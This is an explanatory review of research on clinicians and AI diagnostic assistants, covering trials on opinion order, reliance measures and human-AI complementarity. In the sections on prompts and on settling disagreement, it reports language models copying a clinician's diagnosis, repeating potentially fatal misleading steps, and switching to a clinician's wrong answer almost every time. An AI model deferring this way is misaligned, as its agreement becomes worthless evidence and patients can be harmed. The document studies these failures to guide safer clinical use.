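On the logic questions, people with written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for those with probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The explanation group was also more accurate than the AI alone. On the puzzles, people with probabilities did slightly better, but the differences between formats could easily be due to chance. The puzzle formats also came from different models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, and a specialised puzzle-solver produced the probabilities. Each group had only 20 people.

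As with brain scans and rashes, the difference probably comes from how easily people can check the explanation. A logic question contains everything needed to find a mistake in the argument. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of logic question, seeing the AI's answer raised 27 people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

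A physician can check an AI's written reasons for diagnosing ALS against the patient's record. When the physician is looking at an unfamiliar rash, a well-calibrated probability may help more than written reasons.

A red light beside the ALS recommendation would give the physician a reason to recheck the case, but the physician would still have to find the error. Such a cue takes little time or expertise to use, so it can help a clinician who has to review forty results decide which five to study closely.

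An explanation gives the clinician something to check, though it doesn't show how often such answers are wrong. The reasons given for ALS cited an electromyogram, and a physician who remembered that none had been done could reject the argument without knowing anything about the assistant's record. The physician could do this even if three models had agreed on ALS and the light was green.

A faithful explanation can also help a clinician avoid counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist should hardly change her estimate if the software marks a shadow she had already noticed, but she should change it a lot if the software marks a suspicious spot she had overlooked, even if the confidence figure is the same in both cases.

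## Deciding who gives an opinion first and how to settle disagreement

A clinician and an AI assistant can give their opinions in three orders. The clinician can read the assistant's answer before forming a view, or decide first and then ask the assistant. The two can also answer independently, and the clinician or the software then compares their answers.

An assistant that goes first may suggest a disease the clinician would never have considered, but its answer may anchor the clinician. A clinician who goes first records an independent opinion, but may then defend it against a better one. If the clinician types that opinion into the prompt, it can influence the assistant's answer. If the clinician and the assistant form their opinions separately, neither can influence the other until the opinions are compared, but this takes more time.

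Some doctors already prefer to go first. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), general practice trainees in Germany said they typically worked out their own possible diagnoses and then used a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, has proposed that the AI read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026). The experiment gives some support to showing clinicians the output when they are unsure, since radiologists improved on cases where they would have been unsure alone. But a clinician who is confident and wrong would not see the AI output that could have corrected them.

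### Two trials with the same six cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and up to three next steps. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 however they liked. The others had only ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The study took place in late 2023, so the model is very old by now.

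Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, anchored on their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Access to GPT-4 has helped with other tasks. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment and management decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

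Several of the same researchers then tried giving physicians a fixed procedure. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work on the same six cases in December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with a long prompt setting out each step, without retraining the model.

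In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered with ordinary resources, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

The model then combined the two opinions in a table that listed each diagnosis, marked whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and added short comments on the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group received the table immediately, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Physicians in both groups could then discuss the case with the model before submitting a final answer.

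| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract reports the AI's own accuracy as 90%, which is a rounded median. The AI-first physicians' mean accuracy was only 2 points below the AI's, and the researchers scored just 30 of the AI's answers, too few to conclude much about a gap that small.

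The trial had no group working without AI, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, before they consulted the model. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any benefit from looking at the case again. They might also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they could revise them. That probably didn't matter much, because physicians without AI in the earlier trial had a median of 74% on the same cases.

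Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to tailoring the model for collaboration, since GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in 2023. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed. In the later trial, 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. Physicians in the later trial also watched a demonstration of how to paste in the whole case, so poor prompts would have held few of them back.

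The table of agreements and disagreements may have contributed little. The group for whom it was optional did at least as well as the other group, and the model failed to produce it in 10% of AI-second cases. To find out whether the table helped, researchers would need another group that gets the model's answer without it.

### Whether the order changed the result

The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group, but the data are consistent with anything from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Their calculation overstated the trial's ability to detect even that difference, because it counted cases rather than physicians, and several cases from one physician provide less information than the same number from different physicians. The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate effect of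 order.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. These decisions matter most to patients, but they account for only 4 of the 19 marks per case, so the advantage was about a third of a mark. This was also a secondary result, and the test again treated each physician's cases as independent, which makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

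In the AI-second group, the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after the AI's input. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Most of the falls were by a single mark, but some patients would have been better off with the physician's first answer.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, a smaller study, compared doctors who diagnosed 82 difficult hormone-related cases before consulting an AI called PULSE with others who had its output from the start. PULSE combined a 32-billion-parameter language model with a search of the medical literature. The two groups behaved differently, and the direction of the difference was surprising.

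| | Five junior specialists who went first | Three junior specialists and three residents who had the AI from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right | 6–15% | 12–37% |

Doctors who had the AI's answer from the start differed from it more often than those who gave their own opinion first. If early exposure were the main cause of anchoring, the reverse should have happened. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* suggests that doctors who had the answer from the start treated it as one more source of information while they were still thinking. Those who gave their opinion first returned to a finished case with little new to consider except the AI's answer, which may have focused their attention on it. But the researchers compared only eleven doctors, and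 the two groups had different levels of training, so individual habits could explain the result.

Other experiments described earlier give no clear reason to prefer either order. In the dermatology experiment, the order made no difference to physicians' final accuracy, and judging heart sounds first did not protect physicians from bad advice. A hospital can reasonably choose the order that suits its work. The wording of the clinician's prompt may matter more than the order.

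### When the clinician's answer is in the prompt

Everett and colleagues noticed that the model often seemed not to follow the instruction to think independently. They checked this in 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. When the prompt included a physician's three diagnoses, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three in 48% of cases. When the prompt included only the case, the model's list contained all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers devised this comparison after the trial and the sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference in the diagnoses.

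The copied diagnoses may well have been right, but the table would mark them as proposed by both the physician and the AI, which looks like confirmation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on a much larger scale. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight models, mostly from 2025, and ran each case 20 times. The prompt contained the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or the case with misleading ones. The misleading list left out the right diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take.

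When given the expert's opinion, models included the right diagnosis in their lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. But the expert's list contained that diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. When given the misleading opinion, models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with it, but more reasoning did not consistently reduce the loss in other model families.

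Of the misleading steps that independent clinicians had rated as capable of leading to death, the average model repeated 32% in at least one run. GPT-4o repeated 78%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Newer models may do better, but the range is wide enough that a hospital should test the model it uses.

Copying the clinician's diagnosis makes a second opinion less valuable even when it seldom changes the assistant's accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a clinician is right in 60 of 100 cases. An independent assistant agrees with the clinician in 80% of the cases the clinician gets right and 10% of those the clinician gets wrong. Now suppose another assistant is given the clinician's diagnosis in its prompt and copies it in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

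| | Independent assistant | Assistant that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of agreement | 52 | 76 |
| Clinician right when they agree | 48 of 52 (92%) | 54 of 76 (71%) |
| Clinician's errors exposed by disagreement | 36 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The copying assistant's agreement is much weaker evidence, and it exposes only half as many of the clinician's mistakes. It may still seem more reliable and more pleasant to work with because it agrees more often.

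### Sharing the facts without the diagnosis

Keeping an opinion out of the prompt may seem to conflict with good teamwork, because colleagues need to understand each other. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-authors described how people in conversation build common ground, which is what they both know they have understood. In their theory, according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a statement becomes part of common ground only when the speakers have enough evidence that both understand and accept it.

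*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) illustrates the process with a puzzle. One partner asks "which red piece?", the other says the one with the stripes, and the first confirms and moves on. In medicine, a consultant who hears that a patient "had a reaction to penicillin" would ask whether it was a rash or a collapse before recommending an antibiotic. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classifies similar moves in conversations between people and language models, such as resolving an ambiguity or repairing a misunderstanding. As mentioned earlier, language models make fewer such moves than people. They also tend to presume common ground instead of building it, according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*.

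The clinician therefore has to do most of the checking. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The model corrected the error after the physician using it objected. A physician who had read only the list of diagnoses would probably have missed the error.

Clinicians don't always read enough to notice such things. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 US clinicians working on two complex hospital cases with a language model. In 86% of encounters, they used it to look up facts such as doses, and in 70% they skimmed the answer for the part they wanted. One clinician described the model as "basically like UpToDate but faster".

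The researchers changed the procedure for five of the clinicians, who first wrote the kind of note they would send to a specialist, with a summary of the patient and a question, and used it as the prompt. These five then paid more attention to whether the answer reflected the patient's main problem and constraints. However, they had also received more guidance than the other seven, and the researchers did not measure whether their decisions improved. Still, the approach is easy to try because clinicians already know how to write such notes.

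A note can leave out the suspected diagnosis and still give the assistant the symptoms, examination findings, test results, treatments and question to answer. This reduces the clinician's influence but doesn't remove it, because people choose facts with a diagnosis in mind. A clinician who suspects pneumonia may describe the cough in detail and forget to mention the swollen leg that could point to a blood clot. Pasting in the original record avoids some of that selection, but records often name a working diagnosis, which someone would have to delete.

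### Who answers for the final diagnosis

The wording around the AI's advice can also affect how clinicians treat a disagreement. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested different ways of dividing responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers. In December 2025 and January 2026, 96 physicians in China diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing exam. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

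One group was told that physicians bore full responsibility, and another that physicians and developers shared it equally. A third group saw a reminder about responsibility in the software when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received no such instructions.

| | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
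| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 4 points |

The reminder group was 12.5 points ahead of the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no apparent difference. The low accuracy of the group with equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the poor match between its confidence and accuracy probably wasn't.

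The equal-responsibility group and the reminder group both revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, yet one of them improved while the other may have got worse. This difference is hard to explain fully. The groups began with similar accuracy, and a strong model such as GPT-5.2 should get most licensing-exam questions right, so revising more often after reading its advice should have helped both groups. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

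Each group had only 24 physicians, and everyone knew which instructions they had received. The reminder both mentioned responsibility and interrupted the physician at the moment of disagreement, so a plain message such as "please check this case again" might work just as well. An experiment could easily test this. In daily practice, clinicians might start to click through either message.

No patient could be harmed in the experiment, and a sentence on a screen doesn't change who is legally liable. A hospital that tells its clinicians they share responsibility with a developer should first make sure they do.

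### A procedure for disagreement

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for resolving disagreements between clinicians and AI assistants, but the evidence supports parts of one:

1. The clinician records a diagnosis, and the assistant receives only the facts of the case.
2. If the two disagree, the clinician checks whether they worked from the same facts.
3. The clinician compares the evidence for and against each diagnosis, side by side.
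4. If the disagreement still matters for treatment, the clinician looks for new evidence, such as a test or a colleague's opinion.
5. The responsible clinician decides and writes down the reason.

The argument for keeping the clinician's diagnosis out of the prompt is that the AI may copy it, as Everett's and Lopez's teams found. If the diagnosis is already there, for example in pasted notes, the clinician can add that they are not confident in it. Lopez and colleagues tried this with three models. For GPT-5, it recovered the 10 points lost to misleading opinions without reducing the benefit of good ones, but it was less reliable at stopping the model from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

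Hospital software could also run the assistant several times and keep only the next steps that appear in most of the answers. In the simulations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5%. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps, so the clinician should still be able to see what the software filtered out.

The second step matters because different information is a common reason for disagreement. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) analysed 854 patients whose heart scans had gone through EchoGo Pro, software that looks for coronary artery disease. The software rejected 26% of the scans, mostly ones that cardiologists could interpret. The software and the cardiologists both gave a clear answer for 625 patients, and they disagreed on 113 of them (18%). Disagreement was more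 common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The software worked from the images, while the cardiologists could also consider the patient's history.

If the assistant lacked a fact or got one wrong, the clinician can correct it and run the case again in a new conversation. Correcting it in the same conversation is quicker, but the clinician may have revealed their own diagnosis by then.

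No experiment has isolated the benefit of comparing the evidence side by side. The main argument for it is that a diagnosis can look convincing until the clinician sees a finding that doesn't fit. Clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues preferred displays that showed all the factors at once, such as cards and tables, to ones that required clicks to see details. Clinicians are therefore more likely to read a table, whether or not it improves the decision.

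Arguing with the assistant may not settle a disagreement reliably, because the model may switch to the clinician's diagnosis even when the clinician is wrong. Lopez and colleagues tested how models respond when a clinician disputes a wrong diagnosis with the right one, or a right diagnosis with a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched about 27% and 6% of the time, respectively.

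Suppose a clinician and GPT-5 disagree, one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be. If GPT-5 switches to the clinician's answer, the chance that the clinician is right rises from 50% to about 80%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 44%, because GPT-5 usually rejects good arguments too. A clinician who gives up because the model keeps its answer is therefore relying on very weak evidence. The best way to phrase an argument also depends on the model. Giving reasons made GPT-5 without extended reasoning more likely to abandon a right answer, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to do so.

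New evidence from the patient is more useful. Mahdavi and colleagues asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI contradicted them. They most often said they would order more investigations, and many said they would ask a colleague or review the patient's other data. The questions were hypothetical, and the study didn't test whether these steps improve diagnoses.

On average, the cardiologists said they would need to be 69% confident to do nothing further when they had diagnosed coronary disease and the AI had not, and 65% confident when the AI had diagnosed it and they had not. Taken literally, the second figure means that a cardiologist who was 65% sure a patient was healthy would ignore the AI and accept a 35% chance of missing the disease. The respondents may not have meant their confidence as a probability, but a department should still set the threshold for further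 testing rather than leave it to each doctor's instinct. The threshold should be lower when missing the disease would be dangerous and the test is safe.

Testing after every disagreement would be expensive. In the heart-scan study, it would have meant following up about one patient in eight, some of them unnecessarily. If both diagnoses lead to the same treatment, the clinician may not need to settle the disagreement. When the treatments differ, a colleague can give a more independent opinion by looking at the case before hearing the clinician's or the assistant's conclusion.

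Liu and Wu's experiment gives some support for reminding the clinician of their responsibility at this point, when there is a specific disagreement to think about. Writing down the reason is a further precaution that the experiment did not test. A colleague can later check a specific reason, such as "The assistant did not know about the earlier hormone treatment", but not a general one like "I disagreed with the assistant".

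## Measuring whether clinician and assistant decide better together

Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies that looked at how clinicians feel about AI, whether they accept its recommendations and how well they perform with it. A pathologist can enjoy using an assistant and trust it without diagnosing any better, so attitudes and performance need separate measures. The three outcomes don't include whether clinicians can predict the AI's mistakes, which is the most direct test of their mental model. Attitudes can't substitute for that test, because a pathologist who distrusts an assistant may still know exactly which slides it gets wrong.

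### Liking, trusting, predicting and deciding

Researchers usually measure how much clinicians like an assistant by asking how useful or satisfying it is, or whether they would use it again. A fast, tidy program can score well on such questions even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's output in different formats rated the formats about equally useful, although their results differed between formats.

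Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires too. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 57 measured trust, 41 through self-reports. Only 17 looked at behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and only 6 checked whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's correctness.

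People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only weakly predict how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People can also follow advice without trusting its source. For example, a customer who distrusts a bank adviser might still take the adviser's suggestion because it looks like the best option.

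The quiz suggested earlier, in which clinicians mark the cases they expect the assistant to get wrong, tests whether they can predict its errors. They have to answer before they see the assistant's output, because afterwards they can compare it with their own diagnosis. Good joint decisions are only indirect evidence of a good mental model, because a good diagnostician can reject a wrong answer by recognising the disease, without knowing anything about the assistant.

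The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well clinicians anticipate the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant errs on 15 of 100 cases, and a clinician marks 20 cases as likely errors and is right about 9. The clinician has predicted 83 cases correctly, while someone who predicted no errors would get 85. But the clinician has found 9 of the 15 errors, when 20 random marks would find about 3. Researchers should therefore report what share of the errors clinicians anticipated and how many correct answers they mistook for errors.

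Knowing where the assistant errs doesn't guarantee better decisions. A pathologist may know that the assistant is less accurate on crushed tissue but be no more accurate on it than the assistant is. To find out whether the two decide well together, researchers have to compare their joint diagnoses with a reference standard.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The accuracy of a clinician and assistant's joint decisions doesn't show whether their errors come from following bad advice or rejecting good advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that separate these errors. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on it, so both measures use only cases in which the two differed and one was right.

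relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right one ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance. Either score can be high without good judgment. Someone who never changes an answer scores 1 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance.

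Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a simple text classifier, and the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced its prediction.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
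| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, on a 7-point scale | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting words raised relative AI reliance while trust stayed the same, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change. People given only advice rejected wrong advice in 71.9% of the relevant cases, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise when it was wrong. But those people adopted right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in 28.1%, which suggests that they mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighted words, the gap between the two adoption rates grew to about 8 points.

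*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers should separate how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. How much more often people follow good advice than bad is a rough measure of how well they distinguish the two. This difference is zero for someone who can't tell good advice from bad, however often that person follows the AI.

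A score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can make an explanation look better than it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score, called "appropriate reliance", by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The explanations made people follow the AI somewhat more, with no sign that they got better at telling when it was right.

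### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and an assistant diagnose the same 100 cases. Working alone, the clinician is right on 75 and the assistant on 85. The clinician's relative AI reliance is 0.6 and relative self-reliance is 0.7.

| | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 65 | 65 |
| Only the assistant right | 20 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
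| Neither right | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

The pair beats the clinician but not the assistant, so it falls just short of complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone. If relative self-reliance rises to 0.9, the clinician keeps 9 of the 10 right answers and the pair scores 86, which is enough for complementarity.

Raising relative AI reliance from 0.6 to 0.7 would also give 86. That is half the increase for the same benefit, because only the assistant is right in twice as many cases as only the clinician is. A hospital that wants to improve this pair should therefore consider under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

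The calculation assumes that the clinician always ends up with either their own original answer or the assistant's, and never abandons an answer they both gave. On that assumption, no pair can score above 95, because both are wrong in the other five cases. Real clinicians can sometimes do better, since two wrong diagnoses may prompt a further test that reveals a third, correct one. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measures because the cases reflect collaboration more than reliance, but they would matter a great deal to a patient.

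Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when an assistant is useful to clinicians. For example, it might help a doctor explain a diagnosis to a patient or decide which patient to see first. That is a good reason to measure other benefits too, but a hospital still needs to know whether diagnoses got better or worse.

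Asking clinicians for a first answer, which is needed to measure reliance, may also make an assistant look less helpful than it would be in use. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI helped clinicians more when they reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Researchers could check for this effect by randomly assigning some clinicians to see the output from the start and comparing only the groups' final diagnoses.

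### Three pathologists and a vote

In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the two measures to medicine. In 2023, 32 pathology professionals from ten US medical centres searched 48 images of brain tumours for mitoses, which are dividing cells that help determine a tumour's grade. They first searched alone, then searched the same images at least three months later with an image-recognition network that marked likely mitoses.

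The researchers then used a computer to form random groups of three pathologists and kept only the mitoses that at least two members had marked. The pathologists never discussed a case. To measure reliance, the researchers compared each group's vote with and without AI.

| | One pathologist with AI | Vote of three with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 | |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 | |
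| Marked cells that were mitoses | 82.4% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| Mitoses found | 81.7% | 84.3% | 84.1% |

Voting significantly improved both reliance measures. Fewer than half of the pathologists accepted any given false alarm from the AI in most cases, so a vote usually removed it. For groups of three, the improvements in the last two rows could be due to chance, but larger groups marked significantly fewer harmless cells. The groups were still no more accurate than the AI alone, which raised fewer false alarms and found about as many mitoses.

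No individual pathologist became better at judging the AI, and part of the improvement may have little to do with the AI. A pathologist can judge the same borderline cell differently on another day. The two searches were months apart, and where the pathologist and the AI disagreed, any such change counted as reliance on the AI. Voting reduces these inconsistencies. If three people each keep a right answer 73.5% of the time and their lapses are unrelated, a vote on the same cases would keep it only about 83% of the time. The rise to 96.4% therefore suggests that the groups' first answers were also more consistent, so fewer lucky guesses counted as right answers abandoned because of the AI. A control group that searched twice without AI would have shown how often pathologists change their minds anyway.

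The vote also takes more specialist time. Each pathologist spent about 23 minutes on the 48 images with AI, so a group of three needs more than an hour in total. Gu and colleagues suggest using small groups when the AI and the humans are confident and larger ones for difficult cases.

The experiment also recorded how the pathologists used explanations. For each mark, they could open a card with a heat map, confidence scores and similar images, but they opened it for only about 15% of marks and kept it open for four seconds on average. Of the 29 who used the AI, 14 never opened a card. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that these explanations made no difference, without knowing that many participants had never looked at them.

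### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many kinds of work, including medicine, and all measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, so that tasks with different scoring can be compared.

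| Human-AI pairs compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People, where people were better | +0.46 |
| AI, where AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better partner alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed this. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages poorly predict how much any one assistant will help.

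Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an earlier study that used the same method for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

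A simpler explanation could account for part of it. People tend to favour their own answers, and this does less harm when their answers are better. In the worked example, suppose the clinician is right on 85 cases and the assistant on 75, with the reliance measures unchanged. The pair then scores 65 + 6 + 14 = 85, which matches the better partner instead of falling one point short, even though the clinician is no better at judging the advice.

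The experiments are old by the standards of AI, and most gave people little chance to learn about it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had told participants the right answers as they worked. According to its August 2026 version, pairs with explanations but no such feedback did clearly worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). Pairs with both tended to do better than that partner (g = +0.30), but this estimate is uncertain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier patterns to learn. Still, the result fits the Marvin game, in which players learned from immediate feedback.

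Later reviews in medicine have found a similar pattern. The analysis of 52 clinical studies found that AI can help clinicians but that full complementarity is rare, and that junior clinicians benefit more than senior ones. There is still little evidence on language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Across two of them, the average gain was about 5 percentage points on combined scores for diagnosis and management, but the predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians working with the AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

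About 86% of the 140 studies in the scoping review reported positive results, but "positive" could mean faster work or satisfied users as well as better diagnoses. The studies usually compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone. Of 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can show that an assistant helped, but not whether clinician and assistant together did better than either alone.

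Researchers disagree about which comparison matters. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That comparison is right for a hospital that will keep a physician in charge regardless. A hospital deciding whether a physician needs to check every answer also has to know how well the AI performs alone.

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct it is likely to make the results worse. Their evidence includes the 2024 meta-analysis and the 52 clinical studies. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that one co-author runs an AI health company, that another has invested in OpenAI, and that most of the supporting evidence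 comes from simulated cases, in which somebody has already chosen what information the AI receives. The essay is right that human review can't be assumed to improve accuracy, but the averages don't prove that it must reduce accuracy. The worked example shows that even when the assistant is more accurate than the clinician, small changes in reliance can make the pair more accurate than the assistant alone.

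### Assigning roles as the assistant improves

The case for involving a clinician in a diagnosis depends partly on whether the clinician or the assistant is more accurate. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) proposes reallocating tasks between people and AI as the AI improves, and identifies a "zone of uncertainty" in which it is hardest to decide who should do what. But a less accurate partner can still be valuable if it makes different mistakes. The next table keeps the clinician's accuracy at 75% and the assistant's at 85%, and varies only how much their errors overlap.

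| | Most overlap | Worked example | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| Only the assistant right | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Only the clinician right | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Neither right | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Score with the same reliance | 81 | 84 | 85.5 |
| Best possible score | 85 | 95 | 100 |

In the first column, the clinician can't correct any of the assistant's mistakes, so checking its diagnoses can only lower the score. The clinician would do better to examine the patient, choose the treatment or get information that the assistant lacks. In the last column, the assistant makes 15 mistakes and the clinician can correct all of them.

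A hospital can use these two facts to assign roles. If the clinician is more accurate and the assistant makes different errors, the clinician should decide and use the assistant to check for missed findings. If they are about equally accurate and make different errors, two independent opinions are worth the extra time, with a colleague to settle important disagreements. If the assistant is more accurate but errs on a recognisable kind of case, its answer can be the default for all other cases. The roles can therefore differ between kinds of slide, so the clinician needs to know which kind they are reading.

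Combining two partners' opinions can help even when one partner is clearly better. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, adding one physician's list of diagnoses to a language model's list improved the results for every model tested, although the average physician did worse than most of the models. The improvement was smallest for the best model. The researchers combined the lists statistically, so no physician had to choose between their own diagnoses and the model's.

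As assistants become more accurate, clinicians have fewer errors to correct. Suppose a new version is right on 95 of 100 cases while the clinician stays at 75. Both are right on 72, only the assistant on 23, only the clinician on 3 and neither on 2. If the clinician relies on the assistant as much as before, the pair is right on about 88. That is 4 more than with the old version, but the pair now trails the assistant alone by 7 cases instead of 1.

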